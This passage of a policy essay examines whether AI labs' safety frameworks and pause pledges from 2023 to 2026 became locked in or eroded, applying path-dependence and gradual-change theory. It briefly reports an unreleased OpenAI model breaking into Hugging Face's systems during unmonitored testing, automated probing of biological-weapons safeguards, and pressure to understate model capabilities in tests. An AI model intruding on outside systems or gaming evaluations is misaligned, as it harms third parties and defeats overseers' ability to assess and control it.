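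Crowding out is not enough to cause lock-in either if the choice is easy to reverse. Page's model of public projects assumes that nobody can undo an approved project. He explains in a footnote that without some irreversibility, history would rarely matter, because the decision-maker could undo the past and choose again. A company that controls its own framework is in nearly the same position as that decision-maker.

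The ergodic theorem, a standard mathematical result that Page discusses, makes the point more precise. Suppose a framework can be either strict or loose. In this invented example, a strict framework has a 40% chance of becoming loose each year, and a loose one has a 10% chance of becoming strict.

| Years since the start | Chance of being strict, if it began strict | Chance of being strict, if it began loose |
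|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 60% | 10% |
| 2 | 40% | 15% |
| 4 | 25% | 19% |
| Long run | 20% | 20% |

The starting point matters for a few years and then hardly at all. According to the theorem, this happens whenever the number of possible states is limited, the odds of moving between them stay fixed, and every state can eventually be reached from every other. The first framework can have a lasting effect only if one of those conditions fails. The fixed odds are the obvious candidate. If a strict framework's chance of being loosened fell from 40% in its first year to 5% in its fifth, for example, strictness could last much longer.

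On Page's account, a test on AI should show, beyond positive feedback, that adopting one rule makes the alternatives worse or unavailable and that a different start would have led to a different outcome. In practice, the most useful check is whether major revisions become less likely as a framework ages. Any estimate will be rough, because there are only a handful of companies and about three years of history.

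North's later doubts about the parallel with technology are another reason to seek more direct evidence. If he was right, explaining keyboards or railway gauges does little to support a claim about AI rules. Researchers would have to find each mechanism at work among the people who write and follow those rules, such as evidence that a company dropped a planned revision because its staff would have had to learn new tests.

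### Young rules with few users

In December 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was a little over three years old, and California's SB 53 had been law for just over a year. The Seoul commitments began with only sixteen signatory companies. By contrast, vast numbers of users spent decades building the track and learning the skills that now keep people using the same railway gauges and typewriter keyboards.

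In Arthur's model, a lead of four adopters was too small to win over someone with a strong preference for the other option. A group that small could lock anyone in only if the benefit per adopter were unusually large. This is possible, since one very large market could matter more than a dozen small ones, but it needs evidence.

Fast technical change makes it even harder for advantages to accumulate. In one of Page's urn models, each added ball disappears after a fixed number of draws, so only recent draws affect the next one. Suppose a year's practice with a set of safety tests is worth 2 units to a developer, and new models make that practice useless after two years. The developer's advantage then never exceeds 4 units, whereas it would reach 10 by the end of the fifth year if the practice kept its value.

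Defenders of the theory have a good answer to the argument from youth. Under the theory, small events matter most at the beginning and the barriers grow later, so a rule that is still easy to change in its third year is consistent with the theory. Puffert adds that people seldom have good foresight about new, untested techniques. He cites David's argument that lock-in can happen before anyone knows what the options are worth.

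This answer explains why the early choices could matter, but if the barriers are still to come, the arrangements of 2023 to 2025 are not yet locked in. Early steps matter only if people build on them, and an owner who rewrites a framework from scratch every year or two is not building on them. Two years of near-monopoly can also make very little difference, as they did for Betamax.

Defenders of Pierson's theory should say in advance when they expect revision to become difficult. Otherwise they can explain every easy revision by saying that the process is still at an early stage.

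### What to expect if change is cheap

If early arrangements remain easy to change, large revisions should follow soon after competition or politics shifts. A company that falls behind its rivals would loosen the promises that slow it down, and a new government would discard the rules it dislikes wherever it can act alone. Governments would revoke executive orders sooner than they repealed statutes. A three-year-old pledge would be about as easy to change as a new one.

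Revising a promise should also cost little. If this view is right, a developer that drops a promise will keep its customers and staff and be able to reuse most of its tests. Anthropic's 2026 revision of its policy can be used to check this. Evidence against this view would be a company that wanted to drop a promise but kept it because dropping it was too expensive.

If early arrangements are easy to remove, they should also be easy to restore. Liebowitz and Margolis point out that people who regret abandoning an old practice can go back to it, unlike an extinct species, which cannot return when conditions favour it again. If a serious accident made customers demand stricter safeguards, companies should be able to restore a pause pledge about as easily as they removed it.

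Finally, if frameworks are easy to change, companies under similar pressure should end up with similar ones, even if they started with different ones. They should converge on whatever suits them now and move again when that changes. Lock-in can also produce convergence, because newcomers may copy the incumbents, but then companies should converge on an early design even after it has stopped suiting them.

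## The case that forms persist while their content changes

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), which grades nine AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. The same four companies, along with xAI, had published or updated fuller safety frameworks. The arrangements of 2023 therefore seem to be lasting if one counts frameworks, but breaking down if one reads the pause pledges.

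The institute campaigns for stronger action on AI risk, and several of its graders share its worries, as Axios noted in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). But anyone can check whether a company has published a framework or reworded a promise.

Some political scientists would expect safety frameworks to keep their form while their content changes. They think institutions can't simply be sorted into "locked in" or not, because an institution's outward form often survives while people change what it does. The form of a safety framework is the published document with its usual parts, such as capability thresholds and tests, and its content is what those parts oblige the company to do.

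### What keeps an institution going

The political scientist Kathleen Thelen complained that accounts based on increasing returns explain stability much better than change. In *Historical Institutionalism in Comparative Politics*, Thelen (1999) criticised the model that David and Arthur built around the QWERTY keyboard. Like Ebbinghaus, she found its starting point too open, because earlier political conflicts have usually ruled out some options. She also found what follows too rigid, because in the model people can only adapt to the first choice, and change has to come from an outside shock.

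In a market, firms that lose from a standard adopt it or go out of business, but political losers often stay and work to change the institution from inside. American employers, for example, originally imposed job classifications on unions to control workers. The unions couldn't abolish the system, so they attached their own rules to the classifications and gradually turned the system into a means of union control. By the time Thelen wrote, employers were attacking the system and unions were defending it.

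Thelen also doubts that a head start is enough to make an institution last. Swedish unions organised by the material their members worked with died out because nothing sustained them. When something does sustain an institution, the institution is vulnerable to losing that support. Sweden's Social Democrats had a political programme that could outlast an election defeat, and the party system survived when they lost in 1976. Italy's Christian Democrats relied on handing out state resources, which they could no longer do once they lost power after corruption scandals, and the whole party system changed.

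The same question applies to safety frameworks. If a company keeps its framework because customers ask for it, the company might drop it if customers lost interest. If it keeps the framework only because its rivals have them, one rival dropping its own could lead the others to follow. A legal duty to publish a framework would protect against both risks, but only until the legislature repealed it.

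### Four kinds of gradual change

In 2005 Thelen and the sociologist Wolfgang Streeck distinguished several kinds of gradual change. *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (Mahoney and Thelen 2012) uses four of them: layering, drift, conversion and displacement.

In layering, people add new rules to old ones. European conservatives couldn't dismantle public pensions, so they added voluntary private schemes alongside them and hoped the balance would eventually shift towards the private ones. The AI news site TensorFeed describes a similar addition at AI companies. Anthropic (in December 2025) and OpenAI (in May 2026) each published a second framework to meet legal requirements and kept the voluntary one. If staff and regulators come to treat the legal document as the authoritative one, the voluntary one could lose its influence without anyone repealing it.

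Drift happens when a rule stays the same but changing circumstances alter its effect. Japan's Liberal Democratic Party stayed dominant partly by neglecting to move parliamentary seats to the cities as the population moved there. Compute thresholds can drift too. Suppose better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year. If a model took 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train in 2023, an equally able successor in 2026 would take only about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup>, far below an unchanged threshold. Larger training budgets have the opposite effect because they push more models over the threshold.

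Conversion means using old rules for new ends. The YMCA began with a mainly religious mission, and new leaders turned it into a broader community organisation as society became more secular. A possible AI example came in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department used an export-control directive to order Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of its public release. If export controls exist to keep technology from foreigners, using them to halt a general release gave them a new purpose. But the department cited national security, which export controls have long served, so one could also call this an ordinary use of them.

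Displacement occurs when new rules replace old ones. It can be sudden, as in a revolution, or slow, as when growing markets in China and Cuba drew people away from state-controlled arrangements. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models, then gradually reversed those policies between 2024 and 2026 and sought defence partnerships. Anthropic still had narrower limits, on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

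A company can replace one clause of a document and keep the rest. This is displacement of the clause, but the document persists, so anyone who uses these labels has to say which rule they mean.

### Vetoes and room for interpretation

Mahoney and Thelen argue that the kind of change a rule is likely to undergo depends on how easily its defenders can block changes and how much discretion people have in interpreting or enforcing it.

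| | Little discretion | Much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong vetoes** | Layering | Drift |
| **Weak vetoes** | Displacement | Conversion |

Strong defenders of a rule can block its repeal and usually its open reinterpretation. They find it harder to prevent additions or to make others update the rule as it goes out of date. Conversion also requires ambiguous wording. For example, reformers relied on the clause of the US Constitution that gives Congress power over commerce among the states to advance labour rights in the 1930s and civil rights in the 1960s. A precise rule with weak defenders is easier to replace than to reinterpret.

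A pause pledge in a company's own framework has weak defenders, since no outsider can veto a revision. If the pledge says exactly when the company must stop, the company can escape it only by rewriting it, which would be displacement. If it says only that safeguards must be "adequate", the company can keep the wording and lower the standard, which would be conversion. Statutes usually have stronger defenders, so they should more often acquire additions or go out of date.

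Compute thresholds don't fit the table well. A number leaves almost no room for interpretation, so the table predicts layering, but a number can also drift if nobody updates it. Japan's parliamentary seats don't fit well for the same reason. Discretion matters more when drift comes from lax enforcement, as with American workplace-safety law, which has had very different effects under different presidents. The table is therefore more useful for identifying the tactics open to a rule's opponents than for predicting the outcome.

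Some people change an institution while depending on it. Mahoney and Thelen call them parasitic symbionts and give the example of con men in Kenya who sold forged land documents. The fraud worked because buyers trusted such documents, but as forgeries multiplied, they undermined that trust. Similarly, if enough developers used their safety frameworks mainly as credentials, customers and regulators would stop giving them credit for having frameworks, and the form would lose its value.

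### How a pledge can undermine itself

Besides facing opponents and free riders, a policy can turn its own supporters against it. The political scientists Alan Jacobs and Kent Weaver call this self-undermining feedback. In one version, a policy causes losses that its organised supporters did not expect. Farmers, manufacturers and environmental groups initially backed European support for biofuels. When the effects on land use and food prices became clearer, part of that coalition turned against the policy, and the EU cut its support without abolishing it.

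Self-undermining feedback can also come from a growing number of alternatives. People who lose from a policy have a reason to fund the search for a replacement, and each workable option they find makes the policy easier to leave. In Jacobs and Weaver's remaining mechanism, politicians appeal to voters' dislike of losses. This matters less for company pledges, because nobody votes on them.

A company could easily come to oppose its own pause pledge. If it makes the pledge while its models are far from any capability threshold, it gains goodwill at almost no cost. As the models improve, the pledge becomes more likely to force a pause, and a pause becomes more expensive. The figures in this example are invented and in millions of dollars a year.

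| Year | Chance of a forced pause | Loss from a pause | Expected cost | Benefit of the pledge | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 4% | 200 | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| 3 | 10% | 400 | 40 | 15 | −25 |

The pledge's benefit triples because customers and staff come to value it, so positive feedback operates throughout. But its expected cost rises fortyfold. By year 3 the company would gain 25 by dropping the pledge, and it will drop it unless the switching cost is more than 25.

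Weaver (2010), in *Paths and Forks or Chutes and Ladders*, argues that the chance of a major policy shift depends largely on the balance between positive and negative feedback and on which reforms are available, including small fixes to the existing policy. Here, the company can remove most of the burden by rewriting a single clause, so it has little reason to withdraw the whole framework.

By mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time under verifiable terms. A company gives up little by making a promise like this, because its rivals may never meet the condition.

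Not all of the rising cost in the example is feedback from the pledge, because better models and stronger competitors would make a pause more expensive whatever the company had promised. But Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said that the policy itself created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" (quoted in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, from the newsletter modelrepublic). If a company gave in to that pressure, its tests would become less reliable, and a pledge that depends on them would protect the public less.

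### Following procedures while accepting more risk

A company can also come to accept more risk without rewriting its framework. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that organisations can complete every safety procedure and still move towards disaster. The paper takes this idea from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch in 1986, killing all seven astronauts.

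For years engineers had documented erosion in the seals of the shuttle's booster rockets. Each safe return made the damage look more acceptable. Under pressure to keep to the launch schedule, managers gradually reversed the burden of proof, so that by 1986 engineers who wanted a delay had to show that a launch was unsafe, when originally it had to be shown to be safe. The night before the Challenger launch, engineers warned about the cold, and managers overruled them.

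A run of successes is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. The space shuttle programme had 24 launches without a disaster before Challenger was lost on the twenty-fifth. If every launch has a 4% chance of disaster, the chance of 24 in a row without one is 0.96<sup>24</sup>, or about 38%.

Barkett and colleagues list four causes of this process:

- Competition makes safety work look like an obstacle.
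- People treat the absence of disaster as proof of safety.
- The division of labour keeps warnings from those who make the decisions.
- Overseers become too close to the organisations they oversee.

Their example of weak oversight is the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed, in 2018 and 2019. Boeing repeatedly expanded the powers of a piece of flight-control software, and each time an assessment found the change acceptable. Boeing employees also did much of the certification work for the regulator. Frontier developers likewise write their own safety frameworks, run many of the tests and decide what to do about the results.

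Suppose a developer's tests find a worrying behaviour, but its staff judge it tolerable and the release goes smoothly. The next model behaves slightly worse, but the staff compare it with the previous model and approve it too. If they accept 10% more risk with each release, the accepted risk after ten increases is about 2.6 times its original level. The developer may still have completed all the required paperwork. This change resembles conversion, because people follow the old procedure while applying a lower standard, but it can happen without anyone intending it.

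Barkett and colleagues argue by historical analogy. They chose disasters that investigators had documented unusually well, so their cases show how the process works but not how often it ends in disaster. They also admit that AI companies employ large safety teams and discuss these dangers more openly than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage, and that the revisions to safety frameworks could equally come from organisations learning as they go.

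The paper suggests a partial test for distinguishing learning from normalisation, based on whether a revision was made in response to new safety information or to competitors. But frontier developers release models so often that a revision may closely follow both a new test result and a rival's launch. The direction of change helps somewhat. The paper predicts that normalisation will make procedures more permissive, while learning will qualify or strengthen capability thresholds. However, a company might also sensibly loosen a threshold after learning that a danger was smaller than it had thought. Checking whether the company published evidence for the particular clause it loosened would be more informative.

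This theory explains a slow decline in standards better than an open retreat, because a company that announces it is dropping its pause pledge and gives reasons has made a deliberate choice.

### What would count against this view

The labels for gradual change can fit almost any record. A new clause counts as layering, an untouched one as drift, a reinterpreted one as conversion and a replaced one as displacement. As with lock-in, the claim can be tested only if its supporters say in advance which parts will last and which will change.

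A testable version of this claim would predict that developers keep publishing safety frameworks even as competition intensifies. It would also predict that their most burdensome promises weaken first, especially where a company can change them on its own, and that legislatures add to old rules or neglect them more often than they repeal them.

Frontier AI safety policies have spread as a form. METR, which evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says all its members have one. But the Future of Life Institute found no published framework at Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek, so a developer can still compete without one.

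Even if the form lasts, it may not be locked in, because a company has little to gain from dropping a framework whose promises are easy to keep. The gradual-change view could therefore be right about the outcome even if Pierson's four mechanisms explain very little of it.

If several large developers withdrew their frameworks without replacing them, when no law required them to have one, that would be evidence against this view, because the form would have proved as fragile as the pause pledges. The outright repeal of statutes with strong defenders would also count against it.

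The claim that forms persist while their content changes would also be weakened if a company kept its limits under pressure, even at a financial loss. Anthropic provides such a counterexample. It lost a Pentagon contract after refusing to allow unrestricted use of its model, because it was concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

It is less clear how much those limits rule out. According to the Future of Life Institute, reporters asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He said he did not know how the military had used the system, but that the use did not violate the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision. A limit that depends on human control can therefore stay in force while the human's part in the decision shrinks.

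Stronger evidence would come from a developer that kept a capability threshold, and applied it just as strictly, through several generations of models even as doing so became more burdensome. If most developers did that, the gradual-change view would be wrong about their frameworks, and the case for lock-in would be much stronger.

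## What happened to the companies' safety pledges from 2023 to 2026

The leading AI companies made their first safety promises jointly, at the White House in July 2023, before any of them had published a safety framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and others then wrote their own frameworks, and in May 2024 sixteen companies promised in Seoul that each would have one.

### The White House and Seoul commitments

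The seven companies at the White House were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to let outside experts test their models before release, to label AI-generated sound and images, and to publish what their models could and couldn't do. They also promised to protect the weights of unreleased models, the numbers that training produces and a thief would need to run the model. None promised to stop developing anything. The commitments were to last until laws covered much the same issues.

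In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen companies on public evidence of compliance. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero, so the other five averaged about 54%. These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct, so a company that protects its weights well but discloses nothing about it would also score zero.

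The Seoul commitments went further because companies also promised to hold back models whose risks they couldn't keep within limits they had set themselves. Each company was to publish a framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

Seven of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index had signed at Seoul. By June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline, five of the seven had published frameworks, but four of those five, all but xAI, had since loosened their pause pledges. The other two signatories were Z.ai, which signed as Zhipu, and France's Mistral, which the institute was still urging to publish a full framework.

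### Anthropic's policy before version 3.0

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was the first safety framework of its kind. It paired levels of dangerous ability with packages of safeguards called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. The policy required Anthropic to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach the next level and the safeguards weren't ready.

Anthropic revised the policy three times in the next two years. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the details:

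- **Version 2.0, October 2024.** Anthropic doubled the maximum time between full rounds of testing from three months to six. A model's ability to copy itself and survive independently would now prompt more tests, where it had previously triggered stronger safeguards automatically. Anthropic also added a threshold for models that could speed up AI research.
- **Version 2.1, March 2025.** Anthropic split the AI research threshold in two and added one for help to state weapons programmes. It dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below.
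- **Version 2.2, May 2025.** Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, so that the standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It put this standard into force for the first time later that month.

Most of these changes made the rules less specific. Anthropic said it made them because exact test methods went out of date and a three-month cycle forced its staff to rush. In a review of the first year, Anthropic (2026) admits four lapses, including a round of tests finished three days late and tests in one area that weren't designed to give the required sixfold safety margin. Version 2.0 relaxed both rules. Anthropic judged that the lapses had posed minimal risk, which is plausible for a three-day delay, but it was reviewing its own compliance and then rewriting the rules it had failed to meet.

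The pause pledge, the main commitment, remained in the text through all three revisions, a period of almost two and a half years, while the details around it loosened.

### How binding was the pause pledge?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, that the policy had always contained an escape clause. Many readers had nevertheless taken the commitment to be unconditional.

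In the first version, the clause let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help to prevent it. A footnote in version 2.0 broadened the clause. Anthropic might now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it would then also invest significantly in making the case for government action.

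People still disagree about how strong the pledge was. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, refers to "implied unilateral commitments" to pause, and calls the move away from them the biggest change in the new version. Others argue that the original commitment was stronger than Anthropic now suggests. Williams and Freund thought a pause was unlikely even under the old policy. They also say Anthropic gave the impression that the pledge was binding and failed to correct it.

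The text partly supports both sides. From October 2024, Anthropic could set the pledge aside if a rival was less careful, so the promise to stop was conditional. But Anthropic still had to stop unless it had a reason not to. Suppose a model reached a threshold before its safeguards were ready, and Anthropic knew nothing about its rivals' precautions. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to pause, but version 3.0 would let it continue. Any promise to delay in version 3.0 applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence about its rivals.

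### What version 3.0 removed, kept and added

Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026 and called it a comprehensive rewrite. The company mainly argued that if one developer stopped alone, less careful developers would take the lead.

Anthropic removed the escalating safety levels as well as the pause pledge. The old policy had specified safeguards for two levels beyond current abilities, while the new one covers only the next level. Anthropic had never clearly defined the higher level, so it was partly dropping a promise to work out the details later.

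Anthropic had committed to meeting Security Level 4 for future models, but now only recommends it to the whole industry. This standard, from a scale developed by the research organisation RAND, would protect a model's weights against theft by state-level attackers. Anthropic also removed nuclear and radiological weapons from its list of risks without explanation.

Anthropic also changed its rule on automated AI research, which drew less notice. Under the old policy, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. It still published a report on the model's sabotage risk. Two weeks later,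 version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with a much higher one and turned the affirmative case into an industry-wide recommendation.

This is consistent with a company abandoning a promise as it starts to bind, but it doesn't establish the motive. Anthropic had already noted the difficulty when it released the previous model, Opus 4.5, and a complete rewrite takes longer than two weeks. Anthropic also gave a reason unrelated to competitors, which was that the old policy created pressure to declare models below its thresholds.

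Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. It promised to maintain at least its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors did. These protections include access controls, security measures, and classifiers, which are automated filters that block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic also kept the Responsible Scaling Officer who oversees the policy, the anonymous channel for staff to report violations, and a roughly annual outside check on whether it follows its own procedures.

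Two of the additions are about openness. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers its public models and some internal ones, assesses the overall risk and explains why the company went ahead. Anthropic must also maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that the company describes as "not hard commitments".

The other additions are conditional promises to delay:

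- If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it loses its lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

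Neither promise applies when Anthropic is in a close race with a careless rival, the situation that originally worried the company.

Williams and Freund at first disliked the new version, mainly because dropping the pledge makes it more likely that Anthropic will deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They came to prefer dropping the pledge openly and publishing more after considering two alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and actually stopped, which it believed would have left it unable to do safety research. Or it could have kept the pledge and used the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to play down the extra risk from its models. But they note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and that the new policy requires independent review of Risk Reports only in narrow circumstances.

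The Future of Life Institute recommends that Anthropic restore the pledge. The disagreement is mostly about how much the pledge mattered. If Anthropic would never have paused, it gave up little by dropping the pledge and became somewhat more transparent. But a report in which the company admits the danger and justifies the release is a poor substitute if the public embarrassment of breaking the pledge might have stopped a dangerous release.

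### From version 3.1 to the November pause

Anthropic issued four more versions of the policy between April and July 2026, and several changes tightened it. Version 3.2 allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the company's directors, to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to disclose when it removes material from a public report. But Version 3.4 also guarantees the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance as before. Everyone else with that clearance gets a version with minimal redactions.

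The more important changes were to the definition of automated AI research, because the promises to delay apply only to models that cross this threshold. Version 3.0 set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Now a model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI's contribution to research has plausibly doubled the pace of progress.

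In Anthropic's example of the doubling, developers normally use three times as much computation each year and their algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the pace, they would make two ninefold gains in one year, which multiply to an 81-fold gain.

In Version 3.4, Anthropic also clarified that it will not count the threshold as crossed just because AI tools greatly speed up research, if other obstacles slow it down by as much and the overall pace is unchanged. It argues that the trend might then continue. The argument is reasonable, but the clarification also means that AI can contribute a great deal to research without triggering the promises to delay. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

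Anthropic has kept up the new reporting duties so far. It published a Risk Report in August 2026. In October it completed one of its roadmap goals almost three months early by building an automated system to find ways around its biological-weapons safeguards and comparing it with the efforts of outside bounty hunters, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. It also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026).

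Nine months after dropping its pledge to pause, Anthropic halted the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the halt on 30 November 2026, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but wants to slow it down. He adds that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's, after committing to this on its own.

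The November pause is narrower than the old pledge, which covered training as well as release. It is also a decision rather than a commitment, so Anthropic can reverse it at any time. Still, it complicates the account of steady retreat and shows that a company's promise to pause is a weak predictor of whether it will.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published the first version of its framework in December 2023. Under the framework, OpenAI rated a model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI could release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that risk was high or lower.

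The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), came out on 15 April 2025 and removed the low and medium ratings. It also stopped tracking persuasion, which left biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself as the tracked categories. A model with High capability now needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with Critical capability also needs them during development. OpenAI's leadership can overrule the internal group that advises on whether the safeguards are adequate.

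OpenAI also added an escape clause to this version. It wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI added the clause six months after Anthropic had broadened its own and ten months before Anthropic dropped its pledge in Version 3.0. Version 3.0 therefore can't have started the move towards conditional promises, though it may have encouraged it.

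One critic, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, thought the new structure was more sensible and welcomed its attention to misaligned models inside the company. But the framework doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that a safeguard works, so the critic concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment".

OpenAI's safety rules were seriously tested in the summer of 2026. During testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. On 7 August, OpenAI also concluded that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity.

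OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes the response. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. It was keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, and many Astra experiments would stay paused until they met a stricter security standard. It also required monitoring of training and test runs in which its most capable models use tools.

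So a threshold that OpenAI wrote before any model came near it influenced a costly decision. It is hard to tell how much, because the company was also reacting to the break-in and would presumably have tightened security anyway.

In the same announcement OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework, which Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes as rewriting it. No new text appears to be public as of early December 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which confirmed Astra's Critical rating on 1 September, linked to the April 2025 update. On 18 November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an account of its safeguards from training to release, but not as a third version of the framework.

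Who applies the framework is also disputed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If the report is right, OpenAI kept the framework but broke up the team that had assessed models under it.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Since May 2024, Google DeepMind has extended its Frontier Safety Framework to cover manipulation of people, misaligned models and the use of models inside the company. The Future of Life Institute credits the company for these additions but urges it to reverse its "backsliding on pause commitments". The institute also found it unclear which internal body could halt a release without senior executives' agreement.

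Meta published its first framework in February 2025, just before the Paris summit. It has since given more detail on how it identifies risks and added provisions on loss of control, in which AI systems escape human direction.

xAI has such a document, but little seems to depend on it. The institute found no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision, and no evidence of a meaningful safety team. xAI isn't among the four companies accused of weakening a pause pledge, but that doesn't show its commitments were firm, since its thresholds were already "effectively non-binding".

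### How much weight the index can bear

This account relies heavily on the index for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. The institute carried over 35 of the indicators from its previous edition, which makes comparison over time easier, and added two, on safety incidents and military use. Five companies answered its survey. Each reviewer decided how to weight the indicators, and the institute published only the averages, so readers can't tell whether the panel agreed.

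Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. For safety frameworks, it got a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D.

The institute's campaigning and its panel's sympathies are reasons to discount the letter grades. Mistral, which came last, gave another when it told Axios that the method penalises open models, whose users can add the safety controls they need. These objections matter little for the finding on pause pledges. But the index predates OpenAI's pause in August and Anthropic's in November, so it shows how the companies weakened their promises but not what they did when their models became more dangerous.

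### The outcomes, element by element

The table shows the pledges as they stood in early December 2026. "Weakened" means that a pledge requires less of the company than before, whether or not the company had a good reason for the change.

| Arrangement | Element | Outcome | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | Testing, security and disclosure | Unevenly kept | Average compliance score a little over half |
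| Seoul commitments | Publishing a safety framework | Mostly kept | Five of the seven signatories in the index have one |
| Seoul commitments | Holding back models with intolerable risks | Weakened | Four signatories loosened their own pledges |
| Anthropic | Pause pledge | Dropped | Version 3.0 has promises to delay in two situations |
| Anthropic | Escalating safety levels | Dropped | The policy covers only the next level of ability |
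| Anthropic | Security against state-level theft | Dropped as a duty | Now a recommendation to the industry |
| Anthropic | Affirmative case on automated AI research | Dropped as a duty | Now a recommendation, at a higher threshold |
| Anthropic | Nuclear and radiological risks | Dropped | No explanation given |
| Anthropic | ASL-3 protections | Kept | Unconditional for chemical and biological weapons |
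| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer | Kept | Still oversees the policy |
| Anthropic | Risk Reports | Added | Due every three to six months |
| Anthropic | Frontier Safety Roadmap | Added | Public goals, not binding |
| OpenAI | High and Critical thresholds | Kept | Astra was the first model rated Critical |
| OpenAI | Low and medium ratings, persuasion | Dropped | Removed in April 2025 |
| OpenAI | Safeguards regardless of competitors | Weakened | Escape clause since April 2025 |
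| OpenAI | Monitoring of training runs that use tools | Added | Compulsory for the most capable models since August 2026 |
| OpenAI | Framework as a whole | Under revision | Rewrite announced in August 2026, no new text found |
| Google DeepMind | Pause pledge | Weakened | The index urges the company to reverse this |
| Google DeepMind | Manipulation, misalignment and internal use | Added | Included in later versions |
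| Meta | Pause pledge | Weakened | One of the four companies the index names |
| Meta | Loss-of-control provisions | Added | Included in a fuller framework |
| xAI | Safety framework | Kept | No procedure links its thresholds to releases |

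## What happened to the regulatory templates from 2023 to 2026
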